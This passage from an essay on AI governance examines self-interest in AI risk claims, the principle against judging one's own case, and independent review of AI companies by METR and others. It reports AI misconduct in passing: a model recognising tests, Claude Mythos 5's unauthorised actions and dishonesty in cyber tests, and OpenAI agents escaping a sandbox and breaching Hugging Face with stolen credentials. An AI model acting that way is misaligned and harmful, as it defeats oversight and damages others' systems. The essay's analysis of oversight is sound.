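Loi and colleagues also object to the arithmetic behind some arguments about extinction. These arguments multiply the probability of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people, so even a small probability outweighs any present harm, but that probability comes from experts' opinions rather than observed frequencies. They think such calculations may neglect slower routes to disaster, such as human rights violations that erode democracy until a society can no longer cooperate against a serious threat. They acknowledge that establishing how common this neglect is would take empirical research.

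Their criticism of the probabilities is fair, but it applies equally to estimates of the risk from concentrated power, since the 18% chance of catastrophe in the expert survey is also a collection of opinions. Their account of companies' interests has held up less well. Anthropic's forced withdrawal of its two best models in June 2026 showed that alarm about AI can hurt a company's business, though the fear was of hacking, not extinction. If talk of misalignment were good for business, we would also expect more of the largest listed companies to have mentioned it.

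AlgorithmWatch also has a stake, because it competes for grants and politicians' attention with the researchers it criticises. The paper objects to the $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. It presents AlgorithmWatch's own impact assessments and investigations, which may well deserve more money, as the alternative.

### Why an interest does not refute a claim

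Rejecting a claim because of its source is a mistake that philosophers call the genetic fallacy. For example, a tobacco company has an obvious motive to say that a competitor's cigarettes cause cancer, but the claim is still true.

An author's self-interest hardly matters when the argument contains everything needed to check it. Zuckerberg asks readers to imagine that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer, and then that everyone has one. The second world does sound fairer. He makes the same argument about cybersecurity, but the comparison is weaker there because an attacker needs to find only one serious flaw that the defender hasn't fixed. Readers can reach both conclusions without knowing anything about Meta's business, though knowing about it helps them judge which facts Zuckerberg might have left out.

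A speaker's self-interest matters much more when they ask to be believed because of their expertise or private information. The listener then has to consider how likely the speaker would be to make the same claim if it were false. The listener can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much the answer should affect their belief in the claim.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a planned national AI project would lead to a serious abuse of power (the figures here are invented). A competitor that would lose business to the project warns of such an abuse. The competitor would give this warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not. Out of 1,000 such projects, 200 would lead to serious abuse, and the competitor would warn about 180 of them. It would also warn about 480 of the other 800. Since 180 of the 660 warnings would be correct, the listener's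 estimate should rise to about 27%.

Suppose the warning comes from the project's own director, who has a lot to lose by giving it. The director would give it in only half the cases where the danger is real and in 10% of the cases where it isn't. That makes 100 correct warnings and 80 false ones, so the estimate should rise to about 56%. The director is five times as likely to give a warning when the danger is real, compared with 1.5 times for the competitor.

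| Speaker (invented figures) | Warns if true | Warns if false | Estimate after a warning | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| Director, against own interest | 50% | 10% | 56% | 12% |
| Director who gains from warning | 50% | 40% | 24% | 17% |

If a competitor would give the warning whether or not it was true, the warning would leave the estimate at 20%. It would be evidence of safety only if the competitor were more likely to give it when the project was safe, and a motive to exaggerate doesn't make that so. The competitor's silence would be much more informative, because it had a strong motive to give the warning.

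If five competitors independently gave the same warning, the estimate would rise to about 65%. But they would share an interest and probably read one another's essays, so the fifth warning would add very little.

Nobody knows these rates for a real speaker, but past behaviour gives some indication. A company that has called every rival's merger a threat to freedom probably has a high rate of false warnings.

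### Warnings about one's own product

When a chief executive says that the company's own AI could be catastrophic, the warning can benefit the company, even though it seems to go against the executive's own interest. It can attract customers and investors, because a model dangerous enough to threaten the world must be very capable. It can also help recruit researchers who care about safety, support a case for restricting competitors, and protect the company from shareholders who might later complain that it hid the risk.

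If those benefits lead the director to give the warning in 40% of cases where it is false, instead of 10%, the listener's estimate rises only to about 24%, which is lower than after the competitor's warning.

Zuckerberg is also suspicious of such warnings because, he writes, he does not understand why people who expect AI to destroy most jobs and much of humanity's relevance would rush to build it. One answer is that they think someone more careless would build it anyway, which is Anthropic's stated reason. His question still shows why a warning is more believable when the speaker has given something up because of it.

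Specific warnings usually do a company more harm than general ones. A company commits itself to nothing by saying that AI might end civilisation, but if it reports that a particular model failed a particular test, regulators and customers can act on that. Meta disclosed in its safety report that Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had examined. That weakens the case that the model will behave as well in use as it did when tested. Meta gained little from publishing the finding apart from a reputation for candour.

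Leaders warn less often about their own power, and they can also do this while sacrificing little. Zuckerberg writes that it would be bad for the world, and for him, if he alone decided how to deploy superintelligence. He has promised to let Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for new models and review whether each release meets them. But he controls most of the shareholders' votes, so he can replace the directors. He will give something up only if they block a model he wants to release and he doesn't replace them.

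## Whether a conclusion that favours one's own control deserves extra distrust

A regulator can discount a competitor's warning because the competitor has a motive to give it. Leaders who conclude that they should control a powerful technology also have a motive, but they rarely consider themselves unreliable. Even if their arguments are good, they may still need a reason not to take control.

### Yudkowsky's argument

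In *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people should not cheat to seize power even when they are convinced that everyone would benefit. In his account, a young revolutionary sincerely believes he is better than the corrupt rulers he wants to replace, but once in power he behaves as they did, without having planned to. Yudkowsky claims that people inherited this pattern from ancestors who left more descendants because of it.

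If people tend to feel that their own rule would help everybody whether or not it's true, the feeling is weak evidence that it would. They also can't detect this bias by looking inward. Yudkowsky compares the mind to "corrupted hardware", whose mistaken outputs look to its owner like plain facts about the world. He concludes that people will do better with a flat rule against seizing power than by judging each case. The rule covers even power grabs that would be beneficial, because if it covered only those that *seem* beneficial, people would reply that theirs really was.

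Yudkowsky defends the rule against seizing power by its results, not because he thinks seizing power is wrong in itself. The philosopher R. M. Hare, whom commenters on the essay mention, similarly thought that ordinary people should follow simple moral rules, while an ideally rational being could calculate the consequences. Yudkowsky adds that creatures who overestimated the harm of helping themselves would need the opposite rule, or they would refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen. The argument therefore depends on whether people actually underestimate or overestimate that harm.

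The experiments described earlier support Yudkowsky on the direction of the error and on how hard it is for people to notice in themselves. But the errors in the best field evidence were a few percentage points, and none of the participants was deciding whether to take power over others. The evolutionary explanation is a conjecture, and Yudkowsky appeals to history without giving figures. One commenter offered a simpler explanation of why power corrupts, which is that the same favours that make a builder a good friend make a politician corrupt. If that is right, a leader can do harm without any change of character or any mistaken belief about their character.

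Even a modest bias matters if taking control is seldom the right choice. Suppose that 1,000 leaders each consider taking control of a technology, and that doing so would be best for everyone in 100 cases (all the figures are invented). The leaders recognise 90 of those cases, but 270 of the other 900 leaders wrongly conclude that they should take control too. Only a quarter of the 360 leaders who believe they should take control are right. If 90 leaders had made the mistake instead of 270, half would be right.

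A leader who knows about the bias may not be able to correct for it, because the same mind that made the error also decides how much to correct. As Yudkowsky asks in *Ethical Injunctions*, "Who says that meta-reasoning is immune from corruption?" He observes that people who think they have outgrown their ethical rules always seem to argue for looser ones. Honest corrections should sometimes produce stricter rules. He also warns that some actions go disastrously wrong for reasons the person never considered, so calculating more carefully would not have helped.

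This distrust can also go too far. A commenter on the first essay suggested that people might exaggerate their own untrustworthiness to avoid a terrible but necessary decision. Yudkowsky isn't sure he can endorse a prohibition with no exceptions.

He limits the argument to humans, because he thinks a well-designed AI would have no inherited tendency to be corrupted by power. A leader who took this as a reason to ask an AI system who should be in charge would be relying on a system built by people with the same faults, as another commenter pointed out, and an AI company's own model is hardly a neutral source of advice on whether the company should have more power.

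### The rule against judging one's own case

Yudkowsky's rule forbids cheating, so it doesn't cover most of the ways an AI company could gain power. The company can raise money, hire the best researchers and win government contracts without breaking any rule. An older and broader legal principle is that nobody should judge their own case.

John Locke, in *Second Treatise on Government* (1690), imagines people living without a government, each punishing the wrongs done to them. Self-love makes them lenient with themselves and their friends, and anger makes them too harsh with everyone else, so they need what Locke calls a "known and indifferent judge". Locke rejects absolute monarchy as a solution, which some people had proposed, because monarchs are only men. He thinks a king who judges his own case, and whom nobody may question, is worse than no government, because people without a government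 can at least resist a bad judgement. His objection also applies to a merged AI project, which might end a dangerous race between companies and still leave everyone worse off if nobody could challenge the people running it.

James Madison writes in *The Federalist 10* (1787) that a man's interest "would certainly bias his judgment, and, not improbably, corrupt his integrity". He thinks groups are even less fit than individuals to judge their own cases, because moral and religious scruples restrain people less as more of them act together. That is a reason to doubt that a board will correct its chief executive if all the directors have the same stake.

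Madison did not expect to find impartial judges for most political questions. He accepted that creditors and debtors would both have to vote on laws about debt. His remedy was a republic large enough to contain so many competing interests that none could easily dominate.

Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, calls the principle that no one should judge their own case a half-truth. Sometimes no impartial judge exists, because whoever has the last word also decides how far their own authority extends. The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department over limits on military use of Claude had this problem, since whichever of them set the limits would be judging its own power, over the army in Anthropic's case and over everyone else in the department's.

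Vermeule argues that even when an impartial judge is available, the drawbacks of using one may be too great. American judges rule on requests to remove them for bias, partly because they know the case best. Members of Congress set their own pay. Madison thought this indecent, but he and other delegates to the constitutional convention feared that the states would control members whose salaries they paid. Presidents can pardon rebels without asking the legislature, even though the rebels might be their own allies. Alexander Hamilton defended this power by arguing that a timely offer of pardon might end a rebellion and that even an hour's delay could be fatal.

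All three considerations apply to AI. Developers understand their models better than anyone, a company that needs a ministry's approval may end up doing whatever the ministry wants, and a committee could take too long to stop a cyberattack. However, experts can give evidence without casting the deciding vote, and very few people will ever have to decide within an hour who should run an AI project. Independence is the most serious of the three, because an official who reviews a company may want the company's power for themselves.

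Vermeule's examples also come from a working constitution, in which voters can remove legislators who overpay themselves and Congress can impeach a president who pardons his accomplices. He says designers should ask how much a further safeguard would add to the existing ones. Extreme concentration of power would destroy the existing safeguards, so by his own method an impartial judge would add the most just before that happened.

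He uses tennis to show how restraint can fail late in a contest. In the early rounds of local tournaments, players decide for themselves whether the ball was out, because referees are expensive. Each has some reason to be fair, since the opponent can retaliate. Near the end of a match, there is less time to retaliate, so players make more selfish calls. AI developers that restrain one another now could do the same once one of them is about to win.

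### Seeking power for good reasons

Richard Ngo thinks this also applies to people who campaign against dangerous AI. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, published in 2024 while he was working at OpenAI, he claims that the AI safety community is structurally power-seeking, by which he means what its members do, whatever their motives. He thinks they seek power more than most other advocacy groups do because they care a great deal about results, and power is an obvious way to get results. His other reasons are that they believe the rest of the world will act too late and that they concentrate on recruiting elites who think as they do.

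Ngo expects people to resist proposals that would give their supporters more control, even when the supporters have good arguments. He considers it sensible to judge a proposal by how it would change the balance of power, because people so often invent arguments after reaching their conclusions. He thinks the movement for open-source AI is partly a backlash of this kind. Outsiders are in effect applying Yudkowsky's distrust to other people. The resistance also gives advocates a practical reason for restraint, since even a correct plan may fail if it looks like a bid for control.

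Ngo worries most about the belief that it is one's job to "ensure" that AI goes well. Anyone who believes this will want to control other people because they might ruin the plan. When those people resist, the planner becomes more worried and seeks more control, which provokes more resistance. Ngo recommends informing the public and building mechanisms that keep power dispersed. He also thinks decision-makers' competence matters more than whether they already worry about AI.

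Some readers objected that Ngo's employer was seeking far more power than the people he was criticising, and would benefit if those people had less influence. Ngo had disclosed his job and written that AI companies also strongly seek power, but he thought people already took that into account. Another reader wanted AI safety advocates to become better at winning power struggles. A later commenter argued that AI safety would divide American voters along party lines as soon as it became a prominent issue, however modestly its advocates behaved.

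If the prediction about party lines is correct, it weakens Ngo's advice, because restraint would earn less goodwill than he hoped. It doesn't affect his point that outsiders can't easily tell a sincere bid for influence from a selfish one. But his argument doesn't show that safety advocates are biased, since someone who judged the risks perfectly would also want influence.

### Three hard cases

When several developers each believe that every rival is more reckless, at most one of them can be right. Similar beliefs helped to launch both OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky argues that the industry selects founders who are blind to difficulties, because anyone who could be talked out of groundless optimism would not be running an AI company. He also has a stake, since his organisation is promoting a treaty that would stop these companies, but the selection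 effect is plausible.

A developer that believes it is the most careful could support that belief with evidence that would look different if the belief were wrong, such as an independent comparison of safety records. Even if the belief is true, it doesn't justify exempting the developer from limits that apply to everyone. Strict rules against recklessness should restrict a careful developer less than its rivals, so a developer that believes it is careful should be the most willing to accept them. If it asks for an exemption instead, outsiders have some reason to doubt that belief.

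A leader's conclusion that they should take control should attract considerably less distrust when their government has verified that an attack is imminent. If people with nothing to gain have confirmed the threat, the evidence for it no longer depends on the leader's judgement. In the invented example, suppose that taking control is the right choice in 500 of the 1,000 cases instead of 100, and that leaders make errors at the same rates as before. Then 450 leaders correctly conclude that they should take control and 150 wrongly do, so the conclusion is right 75% of the time.

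But confirming that an attack is real doesn't show that the response to it is justified. *Ethical Injunctions* describes how saboteurs sank a Norwegian ferry during the Second World War to destroy heavy water that Germany needed for its nuclear programme. Eighteen people died. A watchman had found the saboteurs and let them stay, and they did not warn him. Yudkowsky can't bring himself to criticise them, although he thinks Germany very likely would not have built a bomb even without the sabotage.

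A government that responds to a cyberattack by taking over the AI laboratories gains power, unlike the saboteurs who sank the ferry, so it has more reason than they did to doubt that its action is necessary. It should first look for a measure that would stop the attack without leaving the government more powerful afterwards. If none exists, someone else should decide when the emergency is over.

A flat prohibition is hardest to defend when a leader who declines power would leave it to someone worse. If only scrupulous people obey the rule, unscrupulous people will end up in charge. Yudkowsky accepts much of this reasoning. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he writes that Demis Hassabis would be replaced if he tried to shut down Google DeepMind, and that researchers who gave up their salaries would change little because others would take their places.

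However, the pressures that would make a successor carry on also limit what the present leader can achieve by staying. A leader who stays to keep out someone worse has to believe that others could easily take over the job but would do it less carefully. That belief may be true, but it is also flattering, and it depends on judging a rival, which is where self-serving bias is most likely.

*Ethical Injunctions* says that people who decide they must break an ethical rule rarely look a second or third time for an alternative. Here, the leader could keep the job and accept limits that will also bind the next person. If the leader is right that a successor would be bad, those limits are even more valuable, and a leader who still refuses them is relying on never being replaced.

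Yudkowsky's alternative is an international treaty that would put the chips used for the largest AI systems in a few supervised datacentres, with military force as a last resort against anyone who broke the ban. This would give the supervisors great power, but it is consistent with his rule against cheating, because countries would agree to it openly and know in advance how to avoid the penalties. The supervisors would still need someone to answer to, so Locke's question about kings would apply to them too.

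### A ban, a higher standard or another judge

A conclusion that favours one's own control deserves extra distrust, and the right amount depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In the original invented example, suppose an outside panel reviews the 360 leaders who want to take control. It approves 80 of the 90 who are right and 27 of the 270 who are wrong. In the table, each good takeover counts as one unit of benefit.

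| Who decides (invented figures) | Good takeovers | Bad takeovers | Net benefit if a bad one does 1 unit of harm | Net benefit if a bad one does 9 units of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leaders themselves | 90 | 270 | −180 | −2,340 |
| An outside panel | 80 | 27 | 53 | −163 |
| Nobody, because all takeovers are banned | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Letting the leaders decide is the worst policy in both cases. The panel does better than a ban as long as the harm from a bad takeover is less than about three times the benefit of a good one. Above that, the ban does better, because even a fairly reliable panel makes too many harmful mistakes. If the harm is *h* times the benefit, taking control is worthwhile only when the probability of being right is above *h*/(1 + *h*), which is 50% when *h* is 1 and 90% when *h* is 9.

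A ban is therefore most justified for power that nobody could take back and for power gained by cheating, such as deceiving a board, planting hidden loyalties in a model or defying a court. Cheating bypasses the people who might have corrected the leader's mistake. A ban on cheating is also easier to enforce than a duty to do the most good. A commenter on Yudkowsky's first essay noted that people can usually establish whether someone lied, but not whether they served the greater good, and Yudkowsky agreed that he had given this too little thought. However, a leader may one day obey the ban when breaking it would have prevented a catastrophe.

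A higher standard of proof is enough for lawful power that others can take away, and the standard can be lower the easier the power is to reverse. But leaders who apply the standard to themselves will tend to find that they have met it, so someone else should apply it whenever there is time. That person will have some biases, as everyone does, but should not stand to gain from the leader's success or failure. This rules out both competitors and the leader's own staff. No such judge has the authority to decide between the United States and China, and the two governments can only limit each other.

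## Outside review and what makes it independent

An outside reviewer is of little use if the company or ministry under review can choose, pay and dismiss them. Most reviewers of AI companies work under similar terms. Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat did too, until a group of economists changed the terms for some of them and measured the results.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

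Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's regulator. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year to measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney smoke. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one at a textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

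The economists and the regulator randomly put about half of the 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions under new rules for two years. The researchers assigned each of these factories an auditor at random instead of letting it choose one. The auditor's fee of 45,000 rupees came from a central pool and was the same whatever the audit found. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a fifth of the readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors, judged by these re-checks, earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

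Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 80%. About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than those under the old ones, mostly because the dirtiest factories had cut their emissions. These factories had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator saves its harshest penalties for the worst offenders and can cut off a factory's electricity.

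Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the reform didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. The low fees suggest that auditors made up many of the old readings, which makes Gujarat mainly a case of strategic misrepresentation. Sincere bias may be harder to correct. Rewards for accuracy seem to have worked on the auditors but failed with debaters and law students, probably because an auditor could find out the truth just by taking the measurement.

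Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed, but they explain why the changes depend on one another. Re-checks are a weak threat if a factory can still hire the most lenient auditor. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, and a bribe can undo the effect of a generous fee if nobody repeats the readings.

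### Who pays, and whether it helps to say so

Drug research shows that a sponsor can influence results without anyone inventing data. A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and co-authors for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The industry-funded studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results on whether the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. By the usual measures of quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, the industry-funded studies were no worse than the others.

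When a drug company's own trials favor its product, that may be partly because the company is good at picking drugs that work. But the company can also choose a weak drug or dose for the comparison, decide what to measure, or leave disappointing results unpublished. An AI company that commissioned a review of its own power could also choose a weak comparison, by asking whether its control would be safer than control by its most reckless competitor. An honest reviewer might correctly answer yes, and the company could publish that answer as though the reviewer had compared every option.

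The size of the payment can matter too. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake.

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it, but disclosure can backfire. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each received advice from someone who had examined the jar closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. Those advisers suggested about $20 on average when the guessers didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 when they did. The guessers who knew discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration,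 so disclosure left them worse off.

Cain and his co-authors suggest that advisers exaggerate after disclosing a conflict of interest both because they feel freer to once they have given fair warning and because they expect listeners to discount their advice. An executive who discloses a financial interest at the start of an essay on AI policy might argue less carefully afterwards for the same reasons. The evidence for that is thin, since executives have reputations to protect and the advisers were playing for small sums. In later experiments by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein, advisers could turn down the conflict of interest, and more did so when they would have had to disclose it. A disclosure rule may therefore work better on a reviewer who is deciding whether to take a company's money than on a founder who won't give up the company.

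### What METR may see and say

The best-documented outside reviews of an AI company come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. It has reviewed Anthropic's own risk assessments since 2025, starting with *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025). In October 2026 it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because they trusted Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

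The reviewers had read an internal version of the report containing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. Those examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version would therefore have been too reassured. They still can't examine the examples, but they now know that the withheld evidence makes the monitoring look weaker, which only someone who had seen it could have told them.

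In November, METR published a second, more detailed study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The two reviews had different terms, and neither gave METR as much independence as the Gujarat auditors had after the reform.

| | Gujarat after the reform | METR's October review | METR's November assessment |
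|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the reviewer | Researchers, at random | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| What the reviewer used | Its own measurements | Anthropic's internal report | The internal report and extensive other private data |
| What happened to the findings | They went to the regulator | Anthropic could veto or redact them, and did neither | Anthropic could redact private information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

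Anthropic said the November redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason, because publishing such information could speed up the race. But the redactions also hide evidence of how far ahead Anthropic is, which outsiders need to judge its power.

METR could still state its main conclusions freely and list the important evidence it could not discuss. It also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In an earlier review, METR had objected that the company's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

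Some of the terms are improving. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get roughly the same access as an employee, and said that evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate. The Ukrainian journalist Sizov (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»...* that the team has six members, company laptops and office space. Anthropic gave up its veto and limited redactions to categories such as customer data and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

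Anthropic compares this to the way regulators station examiners inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that a bank can't dismiss its examiner, whereas Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it reviews. He quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. A company's auditor would have to step aside for much weaker ties, such as having once lived with one of its managers.

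Money is probably a smaller threat to a reviewer's independence than the need for access. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free access to their models and free computing credits. But it could hardly do its work if the leading companies stopped giving it access. METR's blunt criticism suggests that this dependence hasn't silenced it.

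Reviewers who share the outlook of a company's leaders are harder to detect than reviewers who are reluctant to criticise them. Suppose, with invented figures, that the leaders overlook 30% of the serious dangers in their plans. If a reviewer also overlooks 30%, but for unrelated reasons, both would miss 9% of the dangers. If the reviewer thinks so much like the leaders that they miss 80% of what the leaders missed, both would miss 24%. People who chose their careers because they feared misalignment may be excellent at criticising a company's work on misalignment and still give little thought to the company's power.

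Anthropic is also working with other evaluators, which could widen the range of views, but these evaluators have interests of their own. One is Accenture, a consulting firm that has been Anthropic's business partner since 2025. Hugging Face, which is in early discussions to become another, hosts open models and so benefits when people worry about closed ones.

Even an independent reviewer would lack an agreed way to check the result. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. She worries that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" when companies don't make standard claims that an outsider could disprove. If two reviewers disagree, the public has to decide whose judgement to trust, unless companies publish much more of the evidence.

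The nearest equivalent to Gujarat's re-checks is a test that an outsider runs independently. UK AISI discovered the unauthorised actions of Claude Mythos 5 in its own cybersecurity tests. In October the institute published an analysis of the incident alongside Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic had a reason to blame the test, and the institute had a reason to blame the model because it had deliberately left internet access on. Readers can compare the two analyses, much as the two sides' predictions in the motorcycle case were more useful together than apart. Anthropic called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" rather than excusing it.

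### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers rely on employees to tell them where to look. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In October, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust".

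OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but didn't describe the violations in detail.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that the company told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The letter also warned that how OpenAI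 had communicated about the dismissals was discouraging open disagreement about safety.

The published facts don't show who is right. A company legitimately needs to protect secrets, including from well-meaning employees, and three people who lost their jobs have an obvious reason to defend their conduct. Someone with no stake in the dispute could probably resolve much of it by checking what the researchers shared against the policies in force at the time.

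Colleagues who don't know which disclosure crossed the line will tell the next reviewer less. A company could reduce this effect by writing down in advance what staff may tell an evaluator, and by letting someone outside management rule on alleged breaches before anyone is fired. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues. Its response when an employee shares something embarrassing will show whether staff can rely on that encouragement.

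### Reviewing a judgement about power

These reviews mostly assess the danger from models. Anthropic's August report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, examines the risk that AI agents working inside those companies will go rogue. A company could therefore pass every such review while planning to give one person control of its best model.

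Suppose a government wants to merge its country's AI companies and says this is the safest course. A reviewer would have to start with the options the government compared, because almost any plan can look good against bad alternatives. If the only alternative is an unrestrained race, the reviewer should add others, such as separate companies under common safety rules, or a merged project whose powers expire after two years unless the legislature renews them.

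The reviewer should next find out who supplied each probability, what it is based on, and whether that person gave the same figure before the plan existed. It would also help to calculate how much the figures must change for a different option to win. If small changes are enough, as in the invented choice between one project and several, the reviewer should check whether the doubtful estimates all favour the same option. When the result is that close, an honest reviewer would report that the evidence doesn't favour either option.

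The reviewer would also need to list everyone who gains power or money from the plan, how long they would keep it and who could take it back. For this, the test scores used in a model evaluation matter less than board minutes, voting rights, contracts with the army, and logs of who has used the strongest model without restrictions. The list should include advisers to the developers and ministers, and any reviewer who might later work for the merged project.

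A board or legislature could test the reviewers, although nobody can re-measure the chance of an abuse of power as the engineering colleges re-measured smoke. It could give two teams the same file, tell one that the plan came from the government and the other that it came from a foreign rival, and compare their conclusions. It could also adapt a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, which Duflo and colleagues mention. Under this proposal, the person who hires a monitor occasionally changes something in secret to see whether the monitor reports it. For example, a board could have a manager request improper access to a restricted model. If the reviewers never noticed, their clean reports would be poor evidence that nothing improper had happened. This would test how vigilant the reviewers are, but not how well they forecast.

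### Possible reviewers

Government institutes are good reviewers of companies because they have the technical skill to test models and can handle classified evidence, but they are poorly placed to review their own governments. UK AISI belongs to a department that also promotes the British AI industry, and its staff would need courage to publish a finding that ministers had taken too much control of AI. An institute could review its own government better if it reported to the legislature, had a budget fixed for several years and could publish without a minister's permission.

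Expert panels can draw on people from many fields and countries, as the Delphi study did with its mostly academic participants. But whoever appoints a panel can usually predict its conclusions, because the views of prominent experts are well known. A lottery like the one in Gujarat would help. Qualified people could volunteer for a large pool, and ten of them would be drawn at random for each case. The draw wouldn't remove beliefs that most experts share, so the pool should include historians, constitutional lawyers and people who have investigated corruption, as well as AI researchers.

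Foreign partners have a strong motive to notice if an ally is gaining too much power, because they might end up subject to it. But they may also exaggerate the danger to win a share of the project, and a government can ignore them. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He was right, but the American-led invasion still began within two weeks.

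A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, selected by lot, who hear evidence over weeks or months and recommend a decision. In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia used one to recommend a voting system, a choice in which every politician has a stake. Its 160 members proposed a new system, and almost 58% of voters supported it in a referendum the next year. The proposal still failed, because the government had kept control of the threshold for adopting it and had set that at 60%.

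An assembly is best suited to questions of value, such as how bad it would be to live under one company's control, or how much risk of misalignment people would accept to avoid it. Its members would have no special expertise in estimating the probabilities. They would depend on expert witnesses, so the people whose plan is under review must not choose all of them. An assembly would also be slow, and its members couldn't easily see secret evidence, though a panel with security clearance could examine that evidence and answer their questions.

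AI models could read every email and access log in a case, which no human panel could do. Companies already use them as reviewers to some extent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from misalignment. This may catch errors, but Anthropic makes Claude, and the assessment is partly about Claude's own training.

PowerBench, which tests how 24 models respond to requests for help with gaining power, gives another reason for caution. Martorell and colleagues repeated the requests with the two parties' nationalities swapped. When one party wanted to take power from the other, the odds of a refusal were about 16% lower if the US was losing power than if it was gaining it. When nobody would lose power, the models slightly favoured the US. They showed no overall bias for or against China, but were more reluctant to help it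 take power from its allies and from neutral countries. Swapping two neutral countries produced no bias beyond chance.

When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds of a refusal roughly doubled for requests that would shift power and rose by less for other requests. Models also refused somewhat more often when the user was already powerful. That tendency is helpful in a reviewer, but Martorell and colleagues could detect it only by pooling all the types of request.

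Using models from several developers would solve only part of the problem. Each model refused much more in some languages than in others, but these differences largely cancelled out across the 24 models. A mixed panel should therefore be less sensitive to the language of the documents. But the bias involving the US and China ran in the same direction in American and Chinese models, so adding models from the other country wouldn't remove it.

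The effect is small, with refusal rates for the American and Chinese sides differing by at most 1.7 percentage points. Refusing to help someone is also different from misjudging a plan, and the researchers switched off the models' reasoning, which any serious review would use. A government could check for the problem by running each AI review twice, the second time with the names of the countries and companies swapped, and discarding any conclusion that changed. This could also expose a crude bias towards the model's own developer, but a model that identified the company from other details in the file could still favour it.

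## Rules that bind decision-makers in advance

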